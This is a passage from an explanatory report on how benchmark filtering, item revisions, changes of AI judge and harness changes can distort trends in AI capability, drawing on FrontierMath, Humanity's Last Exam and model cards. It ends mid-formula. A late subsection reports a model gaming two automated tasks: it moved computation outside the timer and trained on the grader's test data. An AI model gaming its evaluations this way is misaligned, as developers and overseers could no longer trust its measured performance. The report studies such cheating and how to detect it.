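A new training method may raise the scores of all later models once, without making them improve faster afterwards. Suppose the eight models improve by 20 points a year, and a new method adds a further 8 points to every model from the sixth onwards. An analyst who splits the series at the fifth model and counts it in both parts, as in the first section, gets a later slope of nearly 30 and a slope ratio of about 1.5. Extending the steeper line predicts that models will reach the threshold, 30 points away, in one year,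 when they will really take a year and a half. Fitting only the last three models would recover the true slope on average, but with the standard error of 8.5.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, discusses a case with even less data. Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. Todd considered four explanations:

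- The score was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusual amount that it could not repeat.
- Models had begun to learn general skills that would keep progress accelerating.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd found the first two most plausible, and noted that a single model barely changes the best estimate of a trend. Later models would stay a constant distance above the old line if there had been a jump, but would keep moving away from it if the slope had changed. Todd therefore proposed watching whether the next one or two major releases were also above trend.

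### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested both possibilities on four measures of capability. These were the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each:

- one straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all others;
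- a line that could bend if the data justified it;
- five smooth curves that steepen, from one that does so very gradually to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve can fit past data better without predicting better. Epoch AI therefore used cross-validation, which tests a curve on data it was not fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured how far off the curve's predictions were for later ones, then added one more observation and repeated. It decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on errors up to six months ahead. To see which differences between curves were meaningful, it also repeated the comparison with observations left out in turn. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

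The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The pair of separate lines performed best across these three. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in scores and a slope two to three times as steep as other models'. The conclusions also held when Epoch AI replaced the frontier models with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

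On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts per task and no outside tools, conditions recent training has not focused on. But the index covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, too little to detect a change in slope reliably.

The three positive results are not fully independent. The mathematics index and the ECI share several benchmarks, and all three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Those fields are convenient to train on because answers are easy to check automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

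Epoch AI could not settle on a single growth rate because several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Over six months these curves predict similar scores, but over several years they imply very different rates. The cause of the steepening is also uncertain, since developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around the time they introduced reasoning models.

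Epoch AI's September update estimates that ECI scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the other. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the fitted bend in METR's series comes in February or March 2024, months before those models. The jump may help explain this early date. When two trend lines are forced to meet, the bend tends to fall where they cross, and Epoch AI's two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. It is harder to explain with a jump why several non-reasoning models also lie on METR's faster trend.

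The update fits the reasoning line to 13 frontier models. It predicts a score of 168.8 for a frontier model released on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about eight months of progress.

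## What happens when items are chosen or dropped after results are seen?

Post-hoc selection means choosing, dropping or replacing items, sets or models after seeing results. It can distort a trend even when every score is correct, and adding more items does not reduce the distortion. Such selection is routine. For example, METR has revised its task suite, and Anthropic has retired research tasks that its models had passed and chosen which benchmarks to include in its index.

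After seeing results, developers and evaluators select what to count in four main ways. They keep only the items that current models fail, remove items that every model solves, remove items that turn out to be faulty, and choose which sets to report. There are good reasons for each practice, but each affects a trend differently.

### Keeping only the items that current models fail

People who write a hard test often try candidate items on a current model and keep only the ones it fails. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it also sets the current model's score to 0%, whatever its real ability.

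Suppose a model's chance of success varies across the candidate items as a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution. The model then almost always solves some items and almost always fails many others, and its average is 30%. (Distributions of this family are the ones Wang found to fit real benchmarks.) The developer runs the model once on 1,000 candidates and keeps the 700 or so that it fails. On some of those the model had a fair chance and was merely unlucky. If $p$ is its chance on an item, its expected score on a second attempt at the 700 is

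$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]} = \frac{0.105}{0.7} = 0.15.$$

If a company's model solves 30% of candidate items on any run, and the company builds a test set from only the items the model fails on the first run, the model scores 0% on that run. Its expected score on a second run is the share of candidates it fails the first time and solves the second, divided by the share it fails the first time. If that is 15%, the score rises from 0% to 15% although the model hasn't changed. An equally able model that finds the same items hard would also score about 15%, but one with unrelated strengths would score 30%. Filtering against one company's model therefore makes competitors with different strengths look better by comparison.

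Statisticians call this regression to the mean. After selection for an extreme result, the next result tends to be closer to the average. On a trend chart, this shift looks like progress. Adding two more models to the example shows how large the apparent progress can be. An older model is two thirds as likely as the filter model to pass each item. A newer model is six sevenths as likely as the filter model to fail each item.

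| Model | All candidates | Filtered set, using the filtering run | Filtered set, after a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Filter model | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| Newer model | 40% | 27% | 27% |

When the chart includes the run used to filter the items, the newer model appears to gain 27 points, but 15 of those points are regression to the mean. The older model even outscores the newer one.

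Running the filter model again removes the artificial zero, but the filtering still distorts the trend by making steady progress look like acceleration. The steps between models are 5 and 12 points, although both were 10 on the full list of candidates. The filter mostly removed items that the two earlier models could already do, which brings their scores closer together. The distortion would be worse if the developer kept only items that the filter model failed five times in a row. That model's score on a fresh run would then be 5%, and the steps would be about 2 and 14 points.

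The underlying noise appears in real results. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part, originally with 48 private problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. If Epoch AI had kept only the 42 problems that the model failed in one run, the model would have scored 2 out of 42, about 5%, in the other. The formula above, with the average lowered to 12.5%, predicts 6%. The match is weak evidence because the two runs used different harnesses and the counts are small.

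The best-known set built with such a filter is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert-written academic questions that left out those the models of the time could solve. The original paper reported a best score of 8%. That figure is hard to interpret as a measure of what models knew in early 2025, because the filter was designed to push scores towards zero. The early part of any trend on this set therefore includes some regression to the mean, although nobody can say how much without scores on the rejected questions.

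*Humanity's Last Exam* has also changed since then, shrinking from 3,000 questions to 2,500. Scale AI, one of its two makers, used models with web search to help find questions whose answers were easy to look up, checked them by hand, and replaced some from a backup pool. The newest version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, switched from the original to HLE-Diamond in October 2026 and measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68%.

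Drawing a trend line from 8% to 68% would be a mistake, because the difference combines real improvement, regression to the mean, and a change in the list of questions. Separating these effects would require scoring the early models on the same 1,000 questions. For questions whose wording has not changed, the stored answers from 2025 would be enough.

Filtering items against existing models is a legitimate way to build a test for future models. But the scores of the models used for filtering don't belong on the trend line, and the scores of models released before them need a warning.

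### Removing items that every model solves

Suppose three successive models solve 150, 180 and 210 of 300 items, so their scores are 50%, 60% and 70%. All three solve the same 100 easy items, and the developer removes these to save money. The models now solve 50, 80 and 110 of the remaining 200 items, so their scores are 25%, 40% and 55%. The gain from each model to the next has grown from 10 points to 15, so progress measured in points per year is 50% faster, even though the models and their answers are the same.

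Comparisons that don't depend on the units still hold. The slope ratio is still 1, because both steps grew by the same factor. The evidence that one model beats another is also nearly unchanged, since items that both models solve don't count in a paired comparison. The developer has cut its testing costs by a third and lost very little, provided it rescores every model on the shorter list. If it doesn't rescore the first two, the series runs 50%, 60%, 55%, and the best of the three models appears worse than the one before it.

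Dropping the items that every recent model solves, rather than those that every model solves, does distort the slope ratio. Suppose each model in the example solves everything its predecessor solved, and the developer drops the 180 items that the last two models both solve. Of the 120 items left, the first two models solve none and the third solves 30, so the scores are now 0%, 0% and 25%. Steady progress now looks like a sudden jump, and rescoring all the models doesn't help, because the items that showed the earlier progress are gone.

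*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) makes this complaint more broadly, arguing that the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. In its FrontierMath example, a model that suddenly solves 60 more of 300 problems may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems required. Lizka concludes that people should not look for speed-ups in such charts at all, though ratios can sometimes cancel out the arbitrary units. That conclusion is about right for a private list that the developer has trimmed, but it seems too strong for a fixed list with published item-level results, where an analyst can check which problems were newly solved.

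Public indexes have the same problem. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had saturated, from the index it uses to rank models. The October version removed three more sets, added two, and took the saturated questions out of another. The best model's lead over the best open-weights model (one whose developer releases the trained model for others to run) grew from 3 points to 12 with that version. So many things changed at once that no one can tell how much of the increase came from dropping easy questions. A reader who joined the two versions into one chart would conclude that open models had suddenly fallen far behind. Artificial Analysis launched a separate index with one continuous scale for tracking progress over time.

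### Removing faulty items

Some items have a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a broken program. Removing them is reasonable, but the way developers find them introduces bias.

When a strong new model fails an item that it should have solved, somebody investigates and sometimes finds that the answer key is wrong, but nobody investigates the items it passes. Suppose the grader marks 300 of a model's answers, rejecting 15 right ones and accepting 15 wrong ones. The errors cancel out, so the model's score of 50% is accurate. The developer then checks only the failures and corrects the 15 answers that were wrongly rejected. Each correction is justified, but the score rises to 55%, which is 5 points too high.

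A trend is distorted most when the developer checks only the newest model. In the first section's table of eight models, Model 8 solved 195 of 300 items. Fifteen extra marks for Model 8 alone would raise its score from 65% to 70%, the later slope from 24 to 30 points a year, and the slope ratio from 1.5 to 1.9. The later slope would then exceed the earlier one by 14 points a year, and 6 of those points would come from checking one model more carefully than the others.

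<br>

Epoch AI has documented two rounds of corrections to FrontierMath's Tier 4. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it fixed two problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and five model configurations gained a mark. The other had an error in the problem statement, so models had to attempt it again. Epoch AI reran only models that had scored over 10%, and two of them solved the corrected problem. One problem is worth only 2.1 points, so this hardly matters here, but retesting only strong models steepens a trend if it continues through many corrections.

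The second round was much larger. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems after | 295 | 43 |

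By these counts, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, had errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher. Even an impartial audit would be expected to raise scores. On a problem with a numerical answer, a wrong key marks almost every correct answer as wrong, while an incorrect answer rarely matches the key by chance.

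Epoch AI rescored some of the older models, which it called "a selection of notable models" in a statement reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Among those it eventually retested was GPT-5 Pro, an October 2025 model. It solved 8 of the 41 private problems (19.5%) on the new version, compared with 6 of 48 (12.5%) in each of the two earlier runs. Because the new list is shorter, solving six problems again would have raised its score to 14.6%. The two additional correct answers could be due to the corrections or to luck, since each earlier run had solved two problems that the other missed.

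The break in the series is a serious problem for models without a score on the new version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave GPT-5.5 Pro 39.6% on the old Tier 4, or 19 of 48 problems. Less than two months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new one, which looks like a jump of 48 points if the two scores are put in one series. But if correct answers could not earn marks on any of the faulty problems, GPT-5.5 Pro solved 19 of only 29 to 31 sound private problems, or 61% to 66%. The comparable jump would then be about 25 points.

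LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a public leaderboard, mixes results in this way. It lists GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6% from April just above Kimi K3's 39.0%, which comes from the new version. The entry's small print identifies the version, but the ranking doesn't account for it.

### Choosing which sets to report

A developer with many internal sets can create a trend without changing any items, by reporting only the sets whose scores rose most. Suppose it has ten sets and a new model is truly 5 points better on each, while the measured gains have a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the three largest gains will average about 8.2 points. If the next model is also truly 5 points better, its measured gain on those three sets will average only about 3.4 points, because chance inflated the previous model's scores on them. The chart would show a burst of progress followed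 by a slowdown, even though the true gain was 5 points both times.

The choice of a subset within one small set can matter even more. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4. The model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to, and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant, and it published both figures. Someone who published only one could have justified either choice, even though one score was more than twice the other.

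The evaluation sets reported vary a great deal between models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected 416 sets from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They kept only 158, partly because they excluded sets with scores for fewer than three models. Even Humanity's Last Exam had scores for only 56 of the 117 models. Zhu and colleagues list selective reporting among the reasons to distrust published scores, but a missing score is weak evidence of it. The set may be newer than the model, or may use images that the model cannot read.

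A developer can reasonably leave evaluation sets out of a report if it chose the reported sets for a stated purpose, such as judging one dangerous capability, and uses the same sets for every model. A reason that the developer comes up with only after seeing the scores is much weaker. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the reason came before or after the scores, because developers seldom list the private sets they ran but did not report.

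### Why sets still have to change

A rule against ever changing a set would also distort trends. If Epoch AI had left FrontierMath alone, the faulty problems would probably have kept even a perfect model to little more than 60% on Tier 4, and forecasters would have seen a plateau in mathematics caused by errors in the answer key. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the corrected version in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. This is also good evidence that the corrections worked, because a model is unlikely to match all 41 answers if some are still wrong.

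Filtering against models can also be defended on practical grounds. Expert questions are expensive, and a question that every model already answers doesn't help evaluate the next one. Zhu and colleagues rated their 158 sets on how well they separate models, how much room they leave for improvement, and how widely they are used to evaluate capable models. Humanity's Last Exam came first, and GSM8K, an older set of school mathematics problems, came 140th. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam never promised an undistorted starting point, but the test was built to be too hard for the models of 2024 and was still useful in 2026.

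Model rankings on FrontierMath barely changed after revisions to nearly half its problems, so people who only want to know which model is best need not worry much about revisions. The slope of a capability trend is much more sensitive to them.

### How to revise a set without breaking the trend

The easiest precaution is to write down, before testing any models, what counts as a faulty item, who decides, and when to retire an item. Reviewers should check passes as well as failures, without knowing which model gave the answer. If checking every answer isn't practical, a random sample will do. The developer then applies each correction to the scores of every model on the chart. If only the answer key was wrong, the developer can regrade stored answers, but if the question changes, the models must be run on it again.

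FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set, follows several of these rules. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports every model's results on all 68 problems in a fixed list of unsolved mathematical conjectures, which Bloom selected from 652. It was a response to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI's successes in research mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other systems scored 0%. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, set a rule in advance that if any problems later have to come off the list, all models will be compared on those that remain. But the set contains only problems that were open in August 2026. Any that AI had solved by then are missing, so the set can't show how fast models were improving before that date.

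Developers who need to filter items against a model can use one that will never appear in the trend, such as another company's. This avoids the artificial zero but does not fully avoid compressing earlier models' scores, because models tend to fail the same items. If the filter model has to be on the chart, it needs to be rerun at least once on the finished set. Having experts rate difficulty instead of using a model avoids both problems but will let through some items that are too easy.

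Anchor items, which stay the same in every version, allow a direct comparison between old and new models. They work best if the developer picks them at random before seeing results. There also have to be many of them. FrontierMath's revision left 31 Tier 4 problems unchanged, and a score near 50% on 31 items has a 95% interval of about ±18 points. That many items are enough to confirm a jump of 48 points but too few to estimate the slope of a trend.

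It is usually better to run several models on both versions and publish the scores side by side. In the example with 300 items, the old scores were 50%, 60% and 70% and the new ones 25%, 40% and 55%. A reader can work out from these pairs that the new score is 50 points less than 1.5 times the old one, and use that to convert any other score. Real revisions never fit a formula so neatly. The models run on both versions also need to range from weak to strong, because a conversion based only on the best models is of little use for the early part of the trend. Epoch AI has kept the old version's page online, so readers can compare the scores of any model that was run on both.

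## What happens when the grader or the test conditions change?

Even if the test items stay the same, a new grader can mark the same answers differently, and a new harness can change the answers a model gives. Either change can look like progress on a trend chart.

### Three kinds of grader

A grading program compares answers with a key or runs the model's code against tests. It gives identical answers the same mark until someone edits the key or the rules for reading answers.

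Human marking can drift when the rubric (the written rules for awarding marks) changes or new raters join, but trained raters can be very consistent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used four sets of English school essays that two trained people had each marked. Their average marks differed by no more than 1% of the scale. When eleven AI models marked the same essays, the gap between the harshest and the most lenient was 15% to 33% of the scale.

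An AI judge is a model that a developer prompts to mark other models' answers. Its scoring drifts when the developer edits the prompt or replaces the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied how to detect such drift by creating it in both ways on about 1,500 items. A harsher version of the prompt instructed the judge to choose the lower of two scores when it was unsure which to give.

Sometimes a developer has to replace the judge because another company has withdrawn it. DRACO, a set of 100 research questions, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its judge. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge instead. The DRACO paper had reported that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points, although the systems stay in the same order. Anthropic therefore warned readers not to compare its scores with the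 original ones.

### How grader errors change a score

Two numbers describe the errors of a grader that marks answers right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that it marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The observed score is then

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

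Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 reports a score of 61%, with 57 points from right answers and 4 from wrong answers it accepted. A more lenient grader, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.80, reports 66.8%. Switching from the first grader to the second raises the score by nearly 6 points without any change in the model.

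The first grader's score was almost correct only because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out at 60%. Rearranging the formula shows what happens at other scores:

$$\text{observed} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

A grader with constant error rates therefore multiplies every true gain by the same factor, which is 0.85 for the first grader and 0.78 for the second. The measured slope is too low, but the slope ratio is still correct.

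Changing graders partway through the series also distorts the slope ratio. Suppose eight models are released three months apart, and their true scores rise steadily from 30% to 65%. If the first grader marks the first five models and the second marks the last three, the measured slope is 17 points a year up to Model 5 and 23 from Model 5 onwards. The slope ratio is about 1.4, although progress never sped up.

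### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, the formula can be inverted:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

For the lenient grader, the correction gives (0.668 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.78, which is again 60%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

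In practice the developer has to estimate the error rates by having people check a sample of the grader's verdicts, which adds sampling error. Let $p$ be the observed score on $n$ items, $\theta$ the corrected score, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. If people check $m_1$ right answers and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

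This table applies the formula to the first grader and a set of 300 items. The checked answers come from outside the set, and half of them are right.

| Answers checked by people | 95% interval for the corrected score |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±10.4 points |
| 200 | ±7.7 points |
| Unlimited | ±6.5 points |
| People mark all 300 test answers instead | ±5.5 points |

The last row suggests that on a small set it may be better to have people grade every answer, at least for the models that matter most to the claim.

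The correction becomes less precise as the grader gets worse, because its standard error grows in proportion to 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a reported score of 30%. Even with unlimited test items, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 human-checked answers. If the judge misses everything, the correction can't help. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge used to detect defects in conversations with AI agents flagged none in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was also zero.

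Other corrections need fewer human labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) fits the judge's numerical scores to human verdicts, and its intervals were nine times narrower than those from Rogan and Gladen's method. But its estimates were off by as much as 14 points when the share of right answers in the human-checked sample differed from the share in the test, while Rogan and Gladen's method had almost no bias in the same comparison. As models improve, the share of right answers changes, so the developer would need a new human-checked sample for each model.

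### When the grader stays the same but the answers change

Rogan and Gladen's correction still assumes the grader's error rates are the same for every model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on a similar assumption when it used 164 human-checked pairs of items from scientific reviews to correct an AI classifier's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

An AI judge can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's, which can reverse a comparison between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two AI judges marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the public benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because both were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Applying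 one shared correction to both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 and 22 points. Correcting each model separately, using its own human-checked sample, gave intervals roughly 100 points wide. A different method, which also uses a sample for each model but relies mainly on the human verdicts when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times its true lead.

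A trend is especially vulnerable to this problem because it compares models that may write very differently. Newer models' mistakes might sound more convincing, for example. If the first grader's specificity fell from 0.90 to 0.75 on a new model's answers, a true score of 60% would appear as 67% instead of 61%. An old judge can also make the opposite error and reject correct reasoning that it can't follow. Freezing the grader prevents neither error. To detect them, the developer needs human-checked answers from both old and new models.

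### How much AI judges differ

Sunkavalli measured how an AI judge's marks change when a new version replaces it. Under a plan fixed before data collection, the judges marked 977 Portuguese essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes moved the average mark by more than chance could explain.

| Change of judge | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
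| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The usual check on a judge is its correlation with human marks, which would not have revealed the largest of these shifts because it was 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Correlation measures whether the judge ranks essays as people do, but a trend line also depends on the level of the marks. Marking each essay several times makes the average mark more precise but doesn't correct its level.

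Changing the judge can also affect more than the average score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weights judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma judge was stricter on a set of specially chosen proposals, but on a broader pool the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, though it wrote a different justification for each. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores. The same judge worked normally on code reviews, so a judge that works on one evaluation set may fail on another.

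Newer judges don't necessarily agree better with people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges, plus two others for reference, on four sets of answers that people had already judged. The best judge agreed with the human verdict 90% of the time on one set and 68% on another. Across four successive releases of the MiniMax model, none of the nine comparisons tested showed a significant improvement. The newest release still changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

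Voting among several runs of the same judge barely improves accuracy, since the runs tend to repeat the same mistakes. Five votes from the smallest judge raised its accuracy on one set from 46.3% to 48.2%. Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. On the set with the lowest agreement, the best judge agreed with the human labels slightly more than people agreed with each other.

Most of these experiments involved essays, proposals or preferences between two answers, where quality is a matter of degree. Drift is probably smaller when a judge only checks a short answer against a key. But private sets increasingly consist of long, open-ended tasks. Anthropic's Real-World Finance v1, for example, has 53 tasks that an AI judge marks against reference answers. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that its new scores on this set were not comparable with earlier ones, which came from a more lenient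 judge.

### Do judges favour their own family?

Developers often use their own models as judges, which could inflate those models' scores. Fiedler's experiment offers a rough check because one of its two judges, Gemma 4 31B, came from the same family as Gemma 3, one of the models being marked. Compared with the unrelated judge, it scored Gemma 3 higher relative to Qwen by 1.2 points on biology and 0.8 points on mathematics. Any bias towards its own family was therefore much smaller than the error of more than 16 points that both judges made on biology.

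In Anthropic's second finance evaluation, which has 294 tasks, a judge chooses the better of two models' work. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred Claude Fable 5's work to its own in 74% of comparisons, so it didn't simply favour its own answers. But the published comparisons included only Anthropic's models, so they can't show whether the judge would favour those models over a competitor's. Zhang and Yang cite earlier work that found judges can prefer answers from related models, and two judges and two subjects are too few to dismiss that concern.

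If a judge model favours all of a developer's models equally, it raises their scores without changing the slope of the trend. Favouritism can distort the trend if the developer switches to a related judge partway through, or if newer models resemble the judge more than older ones do. Anthropic grades two chart-reading tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the OpenAI models originally used as judges. This matters more for comparisons with other companies' published scores than for Anthropic's own trend, provided the same judge grades every Claude model.

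### Changes to the harness

Changing the harness can affect scores more than changing the model. In BenchCAD, models write code that reproduces an industrial part from pictures, and the score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the two shapes overlap. On a sample of 1,000 parts, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.379 without tools and 0.650 when it could run code and inspect its work. Its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 0.356 and 0.610. A chart comparing the older model without tools to the newer one with tools would show a gain of 0.294, but the gain under matching conditions was 0.023 without tools and 0.040 with them.

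Small mistakes in test conditions can distort comparisons between models. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context, the amount of text they can take in at once, even if they could handle a million. It reran the tests on the older Claude Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores. If it had fixed the bug only for the new model, part of that model's apparent gain would have come from the higher context limit.

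Anthropic has also had to correct its descriptions of test conditions:

- **BenchCAD.** The grader rejected some correct shapes, including ones from GPT-5.5, because they were in a different format. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally stated that the grader now accepted both formats. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected this, because the published scores came from runs without the change. It expects the effect on scores to be negligible.
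- **BrowseComp.** This test asks models to find obscure facts online. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.5% when one copy of the model directed several others, compared with 84.3% for a single copy limited to 10 million tokens. The card originally gave the directing copy's limit as one million tokens. On 3 June, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget.

Neither correction changed a score, but the second affects how to interpret the 4.2-point gain. Readers of the original card could have attributed the whole gain to better organisation, when part of it may have come from removing a spending limit.

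Keeping the harness fixed may not be the right choice, because an old harness can limit a new model's performance. For OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, Anthropic fixed a faulty zoom tool and raised the limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then reran its earlier models and found that it had been underreporting their scores.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating buttons in screenshots, Anthropic gives each model the largest images it can handle. Claude Mythos 5 received sharper images than Claude Mythos Preview and scored 87.3% to the older model's 79.3%. When both models could crop the images and run code, the older model scored higher, 93.0% to 90.7%. The 8-point gain is real, since handling large images is useful, but it may have little to do with better reasoning. A developer can separate these effects by publishing two series of scores, one with a fixed harness and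 one with the best harness available for each model.

### When a model exploits the scoring

A grading program's error rates can also change when a new model finds a flaw that no earlier model had used. Claude Mythos Preview did this in two of Anthropic's automated research tasks. In one, the model had to make a training program run faster. It moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured almost nothing. In the other, the model had to forecast a series of numbers. It found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded every run that failed its validity checks, and people reviewed all the highest-scoring runs.

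The times from these runs had to be removed, because a fast time from a stopped clock doesn't measure skill at optimisation. A developer can either exclude such runs or count them as zero, and the two methods can give different averages. Suppose 3 of 30 runs cheat and the other 27 average a 50-fold speed-up. Excluding the three leaves the average at 50, while counting each as zero, as OpenAI does in its test of whether a model can train a smaller one, lowers it to 45. The first figure measures the model's performance when it doesn't cheat, and the second also penalises it for cheating. Anthropic didn't say how many runs it excluded, so readers can't convert one figure into the other. If a developer reports only the best run for a task, the choice makes no difference.

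The checks also need to be equally strict for every model. If a developer starts looking for cheating only after a new model is caught, older models' scores may still include credit gained by cheating, which would make the trend look too flat.

### Keeping scores comparable

The most useful precaution is to store every answer as well as its mark, so the developer can regrade the whole series when the grader changes. Anthropic did something similar when it stopped showing its chart graders the models' private reasoning, re-evaluating all the earlier models even though the change had a negligible effect.

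When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points. But their software had counted any unreadable initial verdict as a vote for the first answer. Because they hadn't kept the raw text, they can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

Developers can also freeze the judge, its prompt and the software that reads its verdicts, but this is hard to guarantee when another company hosts the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli after marking the study's Portuguese essays but before marking the English ones. An open-weights judge is safer because the developer can keep a copy.

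If the judge has to change, the developer can first have the old and new versions mark the same small sample of answers. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, though the smallest change required about 100. With 100 human-marked essays for each version, Sunkavalli could remove almost all of the false 133-point drop, with an uncertainty of about 13 points either way. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls. Under their proposal, the developer rejects the new judge if it gives nearly everything the same score, re-marks all the old answers if it ranks them differently, and makes a simple adjustment if only the average has moved.

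Stored answers don't help when the harness changes, because the model might have answered differently under the new one. The developer has to rerun an older model as a control. On 300 items, one run under each harness gives an interval of about ±5.7 points on the difference, and ten runs under each narrow it to ±1.8. These figures assume that scores are near 50% and that half of the variance comes from randomness in the answers, which Wang found to be typical. A single control may still be misleading, since a larger token budget can help a new model more than an old one. Rerunning several models from different parts of the trend is safer.

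## What can a set still show once models solve most of it?

A score can't rise above 100%, so a fixed set eventually stops registering improvement, however fast models are getting better. Scores begin to flatten long before that, while models still fail plenty of items, and on a chart this looks just like a slowdown in improvement.

### How steady progress becomes a flat line

The usual description of how scores depend on ability is the logistic curve, an S-shape that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If $x$ is how far a model's ability lies above the difficulty of the set, the expected score is

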